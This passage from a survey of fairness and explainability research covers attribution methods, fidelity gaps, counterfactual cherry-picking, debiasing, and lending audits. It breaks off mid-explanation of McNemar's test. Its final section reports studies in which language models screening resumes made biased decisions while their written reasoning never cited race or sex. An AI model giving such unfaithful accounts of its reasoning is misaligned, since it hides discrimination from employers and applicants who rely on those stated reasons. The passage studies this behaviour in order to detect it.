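*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on biases that language models had picked up from ordinary text, which are much closer to discrimination than tags and stripes on images. The models classified online comments from two public collections as toxic or not. The comments mentioned race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers removed comments with slurs about a group, because a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity.

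They used five models. BERT and RoBERTa are older models that they trained on labelled comments. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion and 8 billion) are small chat models that they simply asked for a verdict. To measure bias, they replaced the words that identify a group with words for the other groups and ran the model again. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to its original verdict, $G$ the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ the comment rewritten to refer to group $g'$ instead of $g$, individual unfairness is

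$$\text{IU}(x) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \right|$$

Suppose a model rates a comment about Muslims as 70% likely to be toxic, but rates the same comment as 40% likely to be toxic when it mentions Christians instead and 50% when it mentions Jews. The average of the last two is 45%, so the comment's unfairness is 25 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then applied 16 variants of common attribution methods, took the largest attribution given to any identity word in the comment, and checked whether it was larger where unfairness was larger. These are some of the correlations for race, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

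| Method | BERT | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hide a word, measure the change) | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The two gradient rows start from the same calculation. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the method gives each number its own attribution. The rows differ in how they combine these attributions into one score per word. Averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel, while measuring their overall size ignores the signs.

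Wang and colleagues conclude that the better methods can detect biased predictions. Even with a correlation of only 0.32, the method can sort comments usefully. The half of Qwen3's predictions with the largest gradient attributions to race words had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking the model whether bias had influenced its answers was much less useful. Qwen3 said that it had in only 86 of 4,000 cases, and those answers were less biased on average than the others.

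Explanation methods differ greatly in how well they find bias, and fidelity is a poor guide to choosing one. One common test of fidelity hides the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. On BERT, the DecompX method did best on this test, with a score of 16.1, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. The version of occlusion in the table scored 0.8, close to the worst, but was the best at finding bias.

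Occlusion succeeds partly because hiding an identity word is nearly the same operation as replacing it. An auditor who has a list of identity words and can run the model could also replace those words and measure unfairness directly. The results are therefore more useful as evidence that attributions respond to real bias than as a reason to prefer attributions to a direct test. The list need not be complete, since detection was almost as good with only a few pronouns as with 222 words for each gender. But some biases involve no identity words. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hate-speech detectors are biased against African-American English, which a search for words like "Black" would not reveal.

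Explanations did not help with choosing the fairest model. The researchers compared seven versions of each older model, six of them trained with a bias-reduction method, and four sets of instructions for each chat model. They ranked the versions by average attribution to identity words on one set of comments, and compared this with a ranking by unfairness on another set. No explanation method consistently predicted the unfairness ranking as well as measuring unfairness directly on the first set did, and for the chat models direct measurement predicted it perfectly. When unfairness was measured as gaps between groups in error rates, however, neither approach did better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias-reduction methods also change how attributions behave, so values from different versions are not comparable. A company choosing between two products should therefore not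 assume that the one with less attribution to race words is fairer.

In training, explanations helped again. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for attributions to identity words:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average attribution to identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of $L_{\text{debias}}$. Retraining most consistently reduced the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed. In one run with BERT and Integrated Gradients, that difference fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points for race, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The same method increased the difference between groups in wrongly flagged comments from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers chose the retrained model that did best on those comments.

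The method also relied on direct measurements of fairness, which the researchers used to choose $\alpha$ on a separate set of comments. They think this is why their results were better than those of an earlier study that chose it based on accuracy. They also checked whether the penalty had merely hidden the bias from explanations. After retraining, occlusion and most of the size-based methods could still find biased predictions. Attention did much worse, particularly when the penalty had itself been based on attention.

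Wang and colleagues also ran a small test in which people read 48 comments with explanations and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with measured unfairness when the explanations came from occlusion, the best method, but only 0.12 with the method they found easiest to interpret. The researchers excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering from all these tests, because such a model's verdict depends mostly on the reasoning text and less on the comment.

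### Explanations of unequal quality

A test that averages over everybody can hide the fact that explanations are worse for some groups. Suppose a lender's explanation tool has an average fidelity of 90%, meaning that its simplified version of the model gives the same decision as the original for 90% of applicants. The majority group makes up 80% of applicants and has a fidelity of 95%, and the minority makes up 20% and has a fidelity of 70%:

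$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 76\% + 14\% = 90\%$$

Out of 1,000 applicants, the tool gets the model's decision wrong for 40 of the 800 in the majority and 60 of the 200 in the minority. A minority applicant is six times as likely to receive an explanation that does not match the model.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four public datasets. On each they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a simpler model based on a weighted sum. They then explained both with LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate the whole model, one of them a small decision tree. Group membership was not an input unless they specified otherwise. For LIME and the neural networks, the results in percentage points were:

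| What the model predicted | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps were large in two datasets and small in the others. With logistic regression, the worst group's shortfall was at most 2 points, perhaps because LIME, like logistic regression, fits a weighted sum.

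Balagopalan and colleagues confirm that the larger group sometimes gets the explanations with the lowest fidelity. In the income data, fidelity differs by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the worse-served sex is only 6.9 points below the average. That sex must therefore make up about two thirds of the records, which in this dataset means men.

SHAP had no gap when it used every feature. Because of completeness, its shares always reproduce the model's prediction, so by this measure the explanation cannot be wrong for anyone, even if SHAP credits the wrong features. When the researchers limited the explanation to fewer features, as people often do to make explanations readable, SHAP showed gaps too.

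How much does a fidelity gap matter to someone checking for discrimination? Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple relationship. Let $B$ be the model, $E$ the simplified version that explains it, and $e_a$ and $e_b$ the average of $E - B$ in each group. Then

$$\text{parity gap of } E - \text{parity gap of } B = e_a - e_b$$

If the simplified version gives group B scores that are 10 points too high on average and is right on average for group A, a real gap of 40 points will look like 30. But errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the income data, LIME was wrong much more often for one sex, yet its average errors for the two sexes differed by only 0.8 points. An auditor who compared the two sexes' average scores would hardly have noticed the problem, although many individuals would have received a wrong explanation. The hate-speech results are another reason for caution about fidelity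 gaps, because the methods with the highest fidelity in those tests were not the best at finding bias.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on explanations to predict which law students will pass the bar. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in how often the officer was right about men and women. The researchers estimate that over 200 of some 60,000 applicants a year would get a wrong decision for this reason alone. The estimate shows how harm could arise, but it is weak evidence of the size of that harm because the officer was simulated and the figures for how explanations influence people came from a study of another task.

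Dai and colleagues, also in 2022, used other measures and found that explanation quality can differ between groups. The causes are less certain. Popoola and Sheppard propose three: poor data on some groups, explanations that do not suit the model, and advice that some groups are less able to act on. Balagopalan and colleagues found that gaps in accuracy nearly disappeared on the intensive-care data when they kept only ten features that carried little information about sex. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME got wrong reduced the gaps in three of the four datasets, but training the small decision tree on equal numbers from each group mostly did not help.

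### Explanations that conflict

Even a high-fidelity explanation may be only one of several that an applicant could have received. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. The gradient method ranked a score for family history as the most important feature. SHAP gave most weight to glucose, and in its explanation the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes. LIME and Integrated Gradients also ranked glucose highly, but in their explanations body mass index counted in favour of diabetes. LIME added insulin as an important feature, and Integrated Gradients added blood pressure.

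The methods can give different explanations even when each is calculated correctly, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the patient with an average. But the patient probably sees only one of the four explanations, chosen by someone else.

Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for choice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have been approved if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, and two years later she gets a loan. But she would also have been approved if she had been a man. Bob withholds this explanation, even though it requires the fewest changes and his stated policy is to give the explanation that does.

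Hinns and colleagues define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if it is not the one ranked highest by the procedure the provider is supposed to follow. This definition depends on the procedure, and there can be good reasons for choosing different ones. Alice cannot act on learning that a man would have been approved, so a lender might sincerely prefer to tell her about income. But a procedure that favours counterfactuals she can act on can leave out the one about gender, which she needs if she wants to know whether the lender discriminates.

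They then asked whether an auditor could tell that a provider was avoiding counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. They used public census data and a program called DiCE, which changes one randomly chosen feature, then two, and so on until the decision flips. In one case the auditor had all the code and the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes. The auditor could not detect the avoidance from the first ten people's explanations, but eight of the first 100 people could have been given a better counterfactual than the one they received. When the provider instead claimed to minimise the distance between the person and the alternative, the auditor could detect the avoidance from ten people's explanations.

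Auditors rarely have that much access, and without it, chance makes selection harder to spot because DiCE's explanations vary with its random seed. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs over the same 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, even though it had fewer features to choose from. An auditor who looks only at the quality of the explanations could easily mistake the selective provider for the honest one.

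Rerunning the provider's code is not enough either, because it cannot reveal earlier runs that the provider discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the random starting numbers, and agreeing on common standards within sectors such as banking. An auditor who can query the model can test for bias without the counterfactuals by changing Alice's gender.

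Two lending models may be equally accurate even though one relies on debts and the other on postal codes. Researchers call a collection of models with similar predictions a Rashomon set, and a lender that could tell its members apart could choose one that does not use a protected attribute. Rawal and colleagues argue that common ways of scoring explanations obscure the differences between models. Many of these scores compare an explanation with a "correct" ranking of the features. Suppose one model gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Any explanation that ranks the first feature higher and gets both signs right receives a perfect score for both models. It would still receive a perfect score if the weights were 0.31 and 0.3, so the score does not help an auditor determine how much the second feature counts.

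Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the features listed in an explanation are enough to predict the model's decision. For each person, it finds the people in the data who are most similar on those features alone and checks whether the model's usual decision for them matches its decision for this person. In the career-gap example, an explanation that listed the gap would score 100%, because the model treats everyone with a gap alike. An explanation that listed group would score 70%, because guessing "refused" for everyone in B is right for 60 people and guessing "approved" for everyone in A is right for 80.

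Explanations can also be deliberately made to look fair. On ten models built to do this, AXE always scored the true explanation, which named race or gender, above the false ones. Two older scores, which alter the inputs and measure how much the prediction changes, failed in half of their 20 tests.

AXE measures whether a feature predicts the decision, not whether the model uses it, which is a weakness when one feature is a proxy for another. In these tests, the falsely named features predicted the decision for only 68% to 77% of people. A close proxy for race might predict it for nearly everyone, in which case an explanation naming the proxy would score almost as well as one naming race. AXE also considers only decisions about people in the data, so it cannot distinguish two models that make the same decisions about those people but would treat other applicants differently. Rawal and colleagues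 regard this as correct behaviour, but the difference could matter to a lender about to enter a new market.

### From planted biases to natural ones

Testing whether people notice a bias they do not suspect requires a planted bias, because researchers must know the bias is there to score the test. Planting also makes failures easy to interpret. When people with a heatmap did not notice that a classifier relied on a pasted tag, the researchers could rule out that the tag was irrelevant to the model, because they had checked that adding it changed at least 85% of the relevant answers.

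Explanations could plausibly do even worse with natural biases, which are often weaker and may be divided among an address, a first name and a college. But the comparison is not straightforward, because a heatmap covers thousands of pixels, whereas a lending file may have 20 named columns, and an auditor can read and consider each one. Participants in the 200-person study had no such list.

Success at revealing a planted bias is harder to generalize to other biases. A hospital tag has nothing to do with a child's age, so everyone can agree that a good explanation should reveal a model's reliance on it. But people who disagree about whether a career gap is a legitimate criterion will also disagree about whether an explanation that mentions it has exposed a bias. The hate-speech study avoided this problem because replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" should not make a comment more toxic, though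 this approach works only for biases that somebody has already thought to measure.

Laboratory tests also tend to use a far higher share of biased models than an auditor may encounter. In the experiment by Cardozo and colleagues, half of the models were biased. Suppose a method is right about 80% of models, whether biased or clean, and an auditor applies it to 1,000 models, of which 50 are biased. It will flag 40 of the biased models and 190 of the 950 clean ones, so only about one in six flagged models will be biased. If 500 of the models were biased, four in five flagged models would be. To know which figure is closer for real lending or hiring systems, an auditor needs an independent estimate of how many of them are biased.

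## Attempts to repair a model by following its explanations

When an explanation shows that a model relies on a protected attribute or a proxy for one, the usual repair is to remove that reliance. A developer can drop the feature and retrain the model, or keep it and penalise its attribution during training, as Wang and colleagues did with identity words in hate-speech models. Either repair is almost certain to make the explanation look better, because an explanation assigns no importance to a feature that the model no longer receives. The effect on the model's decisions depends on why it was using the feature.

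### The test-score example

Suppose a college wants to admit every applicant whose ability is 60 or more, and calls those applicants qualified. It can't observe ability, only a test score. The score equals ability in group A but is 10 points too low in group B, perhaps because members of B can't afford coaching. Each group has 50 qualified applicants, and 20 of those in B have an ability of 60 to 69.

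A blind model admits everyone who scores at least 60. A person in group B needs an ability of 70 to reach that score, so the model rejects those 20 people. A group-aware model adds 10 points to every score in B and then applies the same cutoff.

| | Blind, cutoff 60 | Group-aware, cutoff 60 | Blind, cutoff 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of A admitted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qualified members of B admitted | 60% | 100% | 100% |
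| Unqualified applicants admitted | None | None | Everyone in A with ability 50 to 59 |
| Does the model use group? | No | Yes | No |

An explanation of the group-aware model will show that it uses group. If the groups are the same size, the Shapley value for group is +5 points for every member of B and -5 for every member of A. A developer who takes this for discrimination and drops the feature ends up with the blind model. Group no longer appears in the explanation, but the college now rejects 40% of the qualified people in B. Lowering the cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because a score of 55 means an ability of 55 in A and 65 in B, and the blind model gives both the same prediction.

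If the file lists each applicant's school, the retrained model may learn to add points for schools where most students are members of B. This restores part of the correction, but it also helps members of A at those schools and does not help members of B at other schools. The next explanation will show school as a proxy for group membership, and a developer who removes it too will undo the remaining correction.

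In other cases, dropping the feature is right. If admissions officers used to mark members of B down out of prejudice, and a model learned to imitate them, removing the group feature will remove the penalty as long as nothing else in the file can act as a proxy for group. The attribution shows how many points group adds or subtracts. To find out whether those points correct an error or create one, the developer has to compare applicants' scores with how they later performed.

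### Blind and group-aware predictions in real data

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, made this comparison for college admissions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, gives the details. The data come from a national survey that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 into their twenties, and cover 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The researchers predicted college grades from high-school records, then simulated a college that ranks Black and white applicants on separate lists and decides how far down each list to go. They compared the models at the point where 14% of the admitted students would have a grade average below 2.75:

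| Model | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% |
| High-school records adjusted so that both groups have the same averages | 11% |
| Race-aware | 19% |

Black students made up about 10% of the sample. The college could admit as many of them as it liked under every model, so the differences come from how well each model identified the strong students. The race-blind model put some Black students in the riskiest tenth but one of applicants when they belonged in the safest tenth. This error is worse than the one in the test-score example, which a separate cutoff for B would fix. Here, high-school records predicted college grades differently for the two groups, so the blind model also ranked Black applicants in the wrong order relative to one another.

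Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a preference for fairness should change how an institution uses its predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not how it makes them. The evidence is limited because the admissions were simulated, the group of 469 is small, and the data include no one rejected by every college.

Leaving race out of a model can also hide a risk that people would want to know about. *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) reports that when a race-blind model estimates a 1.15% risk of diabetes for Asian patients, close to 2% of them have the disease. If doctors screened only people with an estimated risk above a hypothetical threshold of 1.5%, they would not screen these patients.

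The same logic applies in criminal justice. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a hypothetical city where Black and white residents commit crimes equally often and the police catch every offender, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. On average, a Black defendant with two arrests has therefore committed as many crimes as a white defendant with one. A model that uses arrests but not race to predict who will miss a court date has to treat every arrest alike, so it overstates the risk for Black defendants. A model that also uses race can learn to give their arrests less weight.

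Removing race from a model's inputs may also make applicants' ranks depend more on chance. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) measures how much an applicant's rank changes when the same kind of model is trained on different random samples of the same data. Ranks were unstable under every policy, with at most 9% of applicants consistently in the top 20%. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

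### The case for blindness

In the United States, the law often rules out the group-aware model. Lenders may not consider race or sex, and the Supreme Court has struck down affirmative action in college admissions. Even before that decision, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* predicted that courts would be very uncomfortable with explicit use of race. Lending models therefore leave out protected attributes, but they can still inadvertently favour certain groups, as Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, an audit of about 80,000 personal loans.

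There is also a moral case against using group membership, because even accurate use can hurt the people the law is meant to protect. Suppose an employer wants managers who will stay, and its data show that women leave within five years more often than men. A group-aware model would mark down every woman who applied, including those who would have stayed for decades. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* treats this as plainly unlawful, however accurate the prediction. A ban on using sex protects those women, and they would lose that protection if the law allowed its use whenever it improved accuracy.

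The correction in the test-score example is also unrealistically exact, since in practice 10 points would be an average. A member of B who had been coached would get points they didn't need, and a member of A from a poor school would get none. Both could reasonably complain that the college had judged them by their group. Many people also dislike any use of a protected attribute.

Defenders of group-aware models can answer that a blind model also judges people by an average, and that an average taken over everyone fits the larger group best. Neither side's argument requires an institution to stop recording group membership. A college can leave membership out of its model and still use it to check error rates. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect.

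*The Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (2021) proposes gathering better data about disadvantaged applicants, which it calls "Affirmative Information". If the college had a second measure that was accurate in both groups, it could admit every qualified applicant without knowing anyone's group. This seems the least contentious solution where such a measure exists, but someone has to find the measure and pay for it.

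### Attributing the disparity itself

An ordinary attribution explains a score, and a developer who wants to reduce a disparity needs to know what produces the disparity. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, adapt Shapley values for this purpose. For demographic parity between two groups $a$ and $b$, a feature's share of the disparity works out as the difference between its average Shapley values in the two groups:

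$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A=b], \qquad \sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A=b]$$

In the career-gap example, with independent draws, the method attributes the whole 40-point difference in approval rates to the career gap and none to group. The method is more informative in the test-score example. Suppose the two groups have the same average ability, so B's average test score is 10 points lower. In the group-aware model, the test then contributes 10 points in A's favour and group contributes 10 points in B's favour, for a total of zero. A developer can see that the group input cancels a disparity and that removing this input would bring the disparity back.

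Begley and colleagues tried the method on census records, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They retrained the model with a penalty on the influence of sex, which is the usual repair. Its output no longer depended on sex, but the parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of people. The attribution had shifted to marital status and relationship (whether someone is a husband or a wife, for instance). Someone who checked only an ordinary attribution to sex would have thought the repair had worked. The shares of the gap attributed to each feature still added up to 0.184, because the method's shares always sum to the gap.

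That safeguard adds less than it may seem to, since anyone with data on sex could calculate the gap directly. The new information is the breakdown, which was useful when Begley and colleagues trained a correction to add to the original model's output. The correction can reduce the gap to 0.01 with an accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 84.7% at a gap of 0.1. In a corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset marital status and the other features. As in the test-score example, the model with more equal outcomes used the protected attribute.

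The method requires data on group membership and a fairness measure chosen in advance. It also describes only the current model. If a developer removes a feature and retrains, the other features may take over its share, as they did here.

### The consumer-lending study

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) examined how much such lists of features help a lender. The researchers worked with FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that studies financial technology. Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part, and the researchers added open-source tools including SHAP and LIME. The lending models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and were trained on US credit records from 2009 to 2017. The records did not include race, so the researchers inferred who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

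Each tool had to list the ten features that contributed most to the disparity between minority applicants and others. Nobody knew the right answer, so the researchers tested the lists in two ways. They reweighted the applicants so that a listed feature had the same distribution in both groups, and checked whether the disparity shrank. They also changed the listed features in the applicants' favour and compared the effect with that of changing randomly chosen or closely correlated features.

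Some tools did well on both tests, and others did no better than random choice. The good ones considered both how strongly a feature was associated with minority status and how much the model used it. The poor ones considered only the association, or dropped one feature at a time to see what changed. On the complex models, pairs of the best tools agreed on an average of 5.7 of the ten features, while pairs of the worst agreed on 0.9. Much of the disagreement among the best tools was over near-duplicates, such as two measures of credit-card balances. A lender with a good tool can therefore learn a fair amount about where a disparity comes from.

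Acting on that knowledge was harder. The researchers also asked for fairer versions of the models, and Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a shorter paper with the same title, describe the proposals. Two of them dropped the features most closely related to the disparity. Another gave the people in the training data different weights. Three used a more automated search:

- The researchers' own tool trained the model to predict well and to keep the disparity small at the same time.
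- Another tool combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to guess an applicant's group from the lending model's output, and training pushes the lending model to make the guesses fail.
- The remaining tool tried many combinations of features and settings without using group membership, and left the lender to compare the resulting models for accuracy and fairness.

The researchers' tool measured disparity by the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all scores. In simplified form, training minimises

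$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \, \frac{\bigl|\,\bar{s}_a - \bar{s}_b\,\bigr|}{\text{SD}(s)}$$

where $\bar{s}_a$ and $\bar{s}_b$ are the average scores and $\lambda$ sets how much the disparity matters. Training the model again with different values of $\lambda$ gives the lender a menu of models to choose from.

Dropping the flagged features did not significantly reduce disparities, and it often made predictions much worse. The automated searches found models with smaller disparities and little loss of accuracy, though no search method was best for every type of model and measure of disparity. The improvements also persisted on a new set of applicants in which the minority share was about 30% instead of 20% and the groups' default rates differed more.

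The tests of the lists suggest why dropping the listed features failed. Reweighting applicants to equalise one feature across groups also makes the groups more alike on correlated features, and this reduced disparities a lot. Changing the listed features on their own reduced disparities less. A credit file may record payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate entries, and a model that loses one entry can get most of the same information from the other two. Each feature dropped therefore lowers the model's accuracy somewhat but leaves most of the disparity.

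These results concern a lender dropping features mechanically from a list. The credit bureau had hidden the features' exact descriptions, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending to replace a troublesome feature with a better one, as lenders do when they use the ratio of debt to income instead of income alone. Only two proposals relied on dropping features, and the models lacked the revisions a real lender would make. The results are consistent with the earlier study by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, in which a targeted summary nearly eliminated a difference in approval rates. The lender in that study refitted the whole model, which is closer to an automated search than to dropping features.

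The law gives lenders mixed incentives to search for less discriminatory models. A lender can lose a disparate-impact case, which challenges a neutral practice for its unequal effects, if a less discriminatory alternative would serve its business need. The CFPB's 2026 rule weakens that incentive by removing the effects test from the agency's credit regulation. Some lenders also fear that using a search tool that relies on race in training could itself count as unequal treatment. They may prefer a tool that uses race only to compare finished models, or not at all.

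### Removing influence without shifting it to proxies

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show exactly how dropping a protected attribute can strengthen a proxy. Suppose loan officers set interest rates according to salary and race. Write $x_1$ for an applicant's relative salary, $z$ for race (higher for white applicants) and $\beta_0$ for the base rate:

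$$y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$$

The file also contains $x_2$, the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, which the officers ignored. A developer now trains a model on these decisions and leaves race out. Neighbourhood helps to predict the rates because it correlates with race. If that correlation is $r$, salary is unrelated to both, and all the variables are on the same scale, the model learns

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 - x_1 - r x_2$$

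If the correlation $r$ between race and neighbourhood is 0.5, dropping race from the model gives neighbourhood half the weight that race used to have. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, because the model now penalises people for something that the officers never considered. Dropping race avoids this only when $r$ is zero.

Their solution is to include race in training and remove it afterwards. A model that receives race can attribute its effect to race, so neighbourhood gets no weight. When the lender scores an applicant, it runs the model once for each possible value of race and averages the results according to how common each value is:

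$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_z P(z)\,\hat{y}(x, z)$$

In the example, this gives $\beta_0 - x_1 - \bar{z}$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z$. Race now adds the same constant to everybody's rate, and salary has the same effect as before. The lender needs to know the race of the people in its training data but not the race of new applicants.

Grabowicz and colleagues tested the method with logistic regressions on artificial data, varying the correlation between a feature and the protected attribute. As the correlation rose, the model that dropped the attribute relied more and more on the feature, while their model did not. Their method also produced a smaller gap in demographic parity. On records of reoffending, German credit and US incomes, it removed the protected attribute's influence and kept the influence of the two features most correlated with that attribute.

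Most of the competing methods achieved smaller parity gaps on those records, but their accuracy was significantly lower. They reduced the gaps by using the protected attribute or changing the weight of the correlated features, which Grabowicz and colleagues regard as induced discrimination. For instance, penalising features associated with men can hurt women who have short hair or can program. Someone who cares most about equal outcomes might still prefer the competing methods.

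The averaging method assumes that the data contain every important influence on the decisions, and that the officers' use of the other features was legitimate. It suits past decisions in which officers added a penalty for race to otherwise sound criteria, but not the test-score example, where the criterion itself is faulty. With two groups of equal size, averaging would add 5 points to everyone's score. Applicants would then need a test score of 55, which corresponds to an ability of 55 in A and 65 in B. The college would admit some unqualified members of A and still reject some qualified members of B.

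For such cases, Grabowicz and colleagues propose correcting the faulty feature first. If discrimination has affected salaries, the bank would estimate and remove that effect before using salary to set a rate. In the test-score example, the college would add 5 points to every score in B and subtract 5 from every score in A. All scores would then be 5 points below ability, and a cutoff of 55 would admit exactly the qualified applicants. But the college would have to know each applicant's group to make the correction, and an explanation that covered this step would show that it used group membership. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest that an applicant's employer could supply a corrected salary, and a testing company could likewise supply corrected scores. The college's own model would then be blind to group membership, because the testing company would already have used it to correct the scores.

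## Whether language models' stated reasons disclose their biases

A language model that screens job applications can write out its reasons before each decision, and an employer could read them to look for bias. To test whether this works, researchers give a model two versions of an application that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's sex. If the decision changes, they check whether the reasoning for either version cites that attribute.

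Turpin and colleagues began checking written reasoning in this way in 2023. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that models sometimes relied on social stereotypes that their chain of thought did not name. It also reproduces an example from later work by Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never sex, and an explanation from either version would look reasonable to someone who read it alone.

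### The hiring study

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the test on 111 real resumes of IT workers, changing the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They used commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

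With a simple prompt, the models invited Black and white candidates to interview at nearly equal rates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps remained about as large when the researchers deleted the careers page's language about diversity.

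Asking for reasons also changed the models' decisions. When the three commercial models answered only yes or no, a description of Meta's culture produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write a short chain of thought first, but returned when the researchers added the instruction to be selective. Asking for an explanation therefore does not reliably remove bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on resumes from Singapore, found that asking for a rationale may even amplify it.

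Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of either in the conditions where the decisions were biased. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length before answering, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The decision flipped for 63 resumes, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

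In one of these pairs, the candidates were Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both had about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and a military background. The model accepted Williams, calling her skills "transferable" and her resume interview-worthy "despite some format issues". It rejected Baker, citing his "outdated resume format" and his mostly government and military experience. An employer who read only Baker's rejection would see ordinary reasons for turning someone down and have no cause for suspicion.

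The models still showed bias when names were removed. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The two pairs are of broadly similar standing and in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, though the researchers acknowledge that a college can signal more than race. In the Singapore study, models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone on an anonymised resume, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Those models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men, so the bias does not always run in the direction that Karvonen and Marks found.

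### Separating bias from chance

A flipped decision is weak evidence of bias on its own, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a medical system changed its action in 8.7% of repeat runs with the same prompt. Some of the 63 flips may also have been random, in which case there was no bias for the reasoning to disclose. But chance should flip decisions equally often in both directions, so it can't easily explain a gap of 10 points.

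McNemar's test makes this argument precise. Suppose, with invented counts, that a lender's model judges 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's religion. In 2,145 pairs, the model makes the same decision twice. In 224 it approves only the member of a minority religion, and in 131 it approves only the member of the majority religion. Write $b$ and $c$ for these two counts and $n$ for the number of pairs. The effect is the difference between the two approval rates:

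$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{224-131}{2500} \approx 3.7\%$$

The test ignores the pairs that agree and asks whether the 355 flips are too lopsided to be a run of coin tosses:

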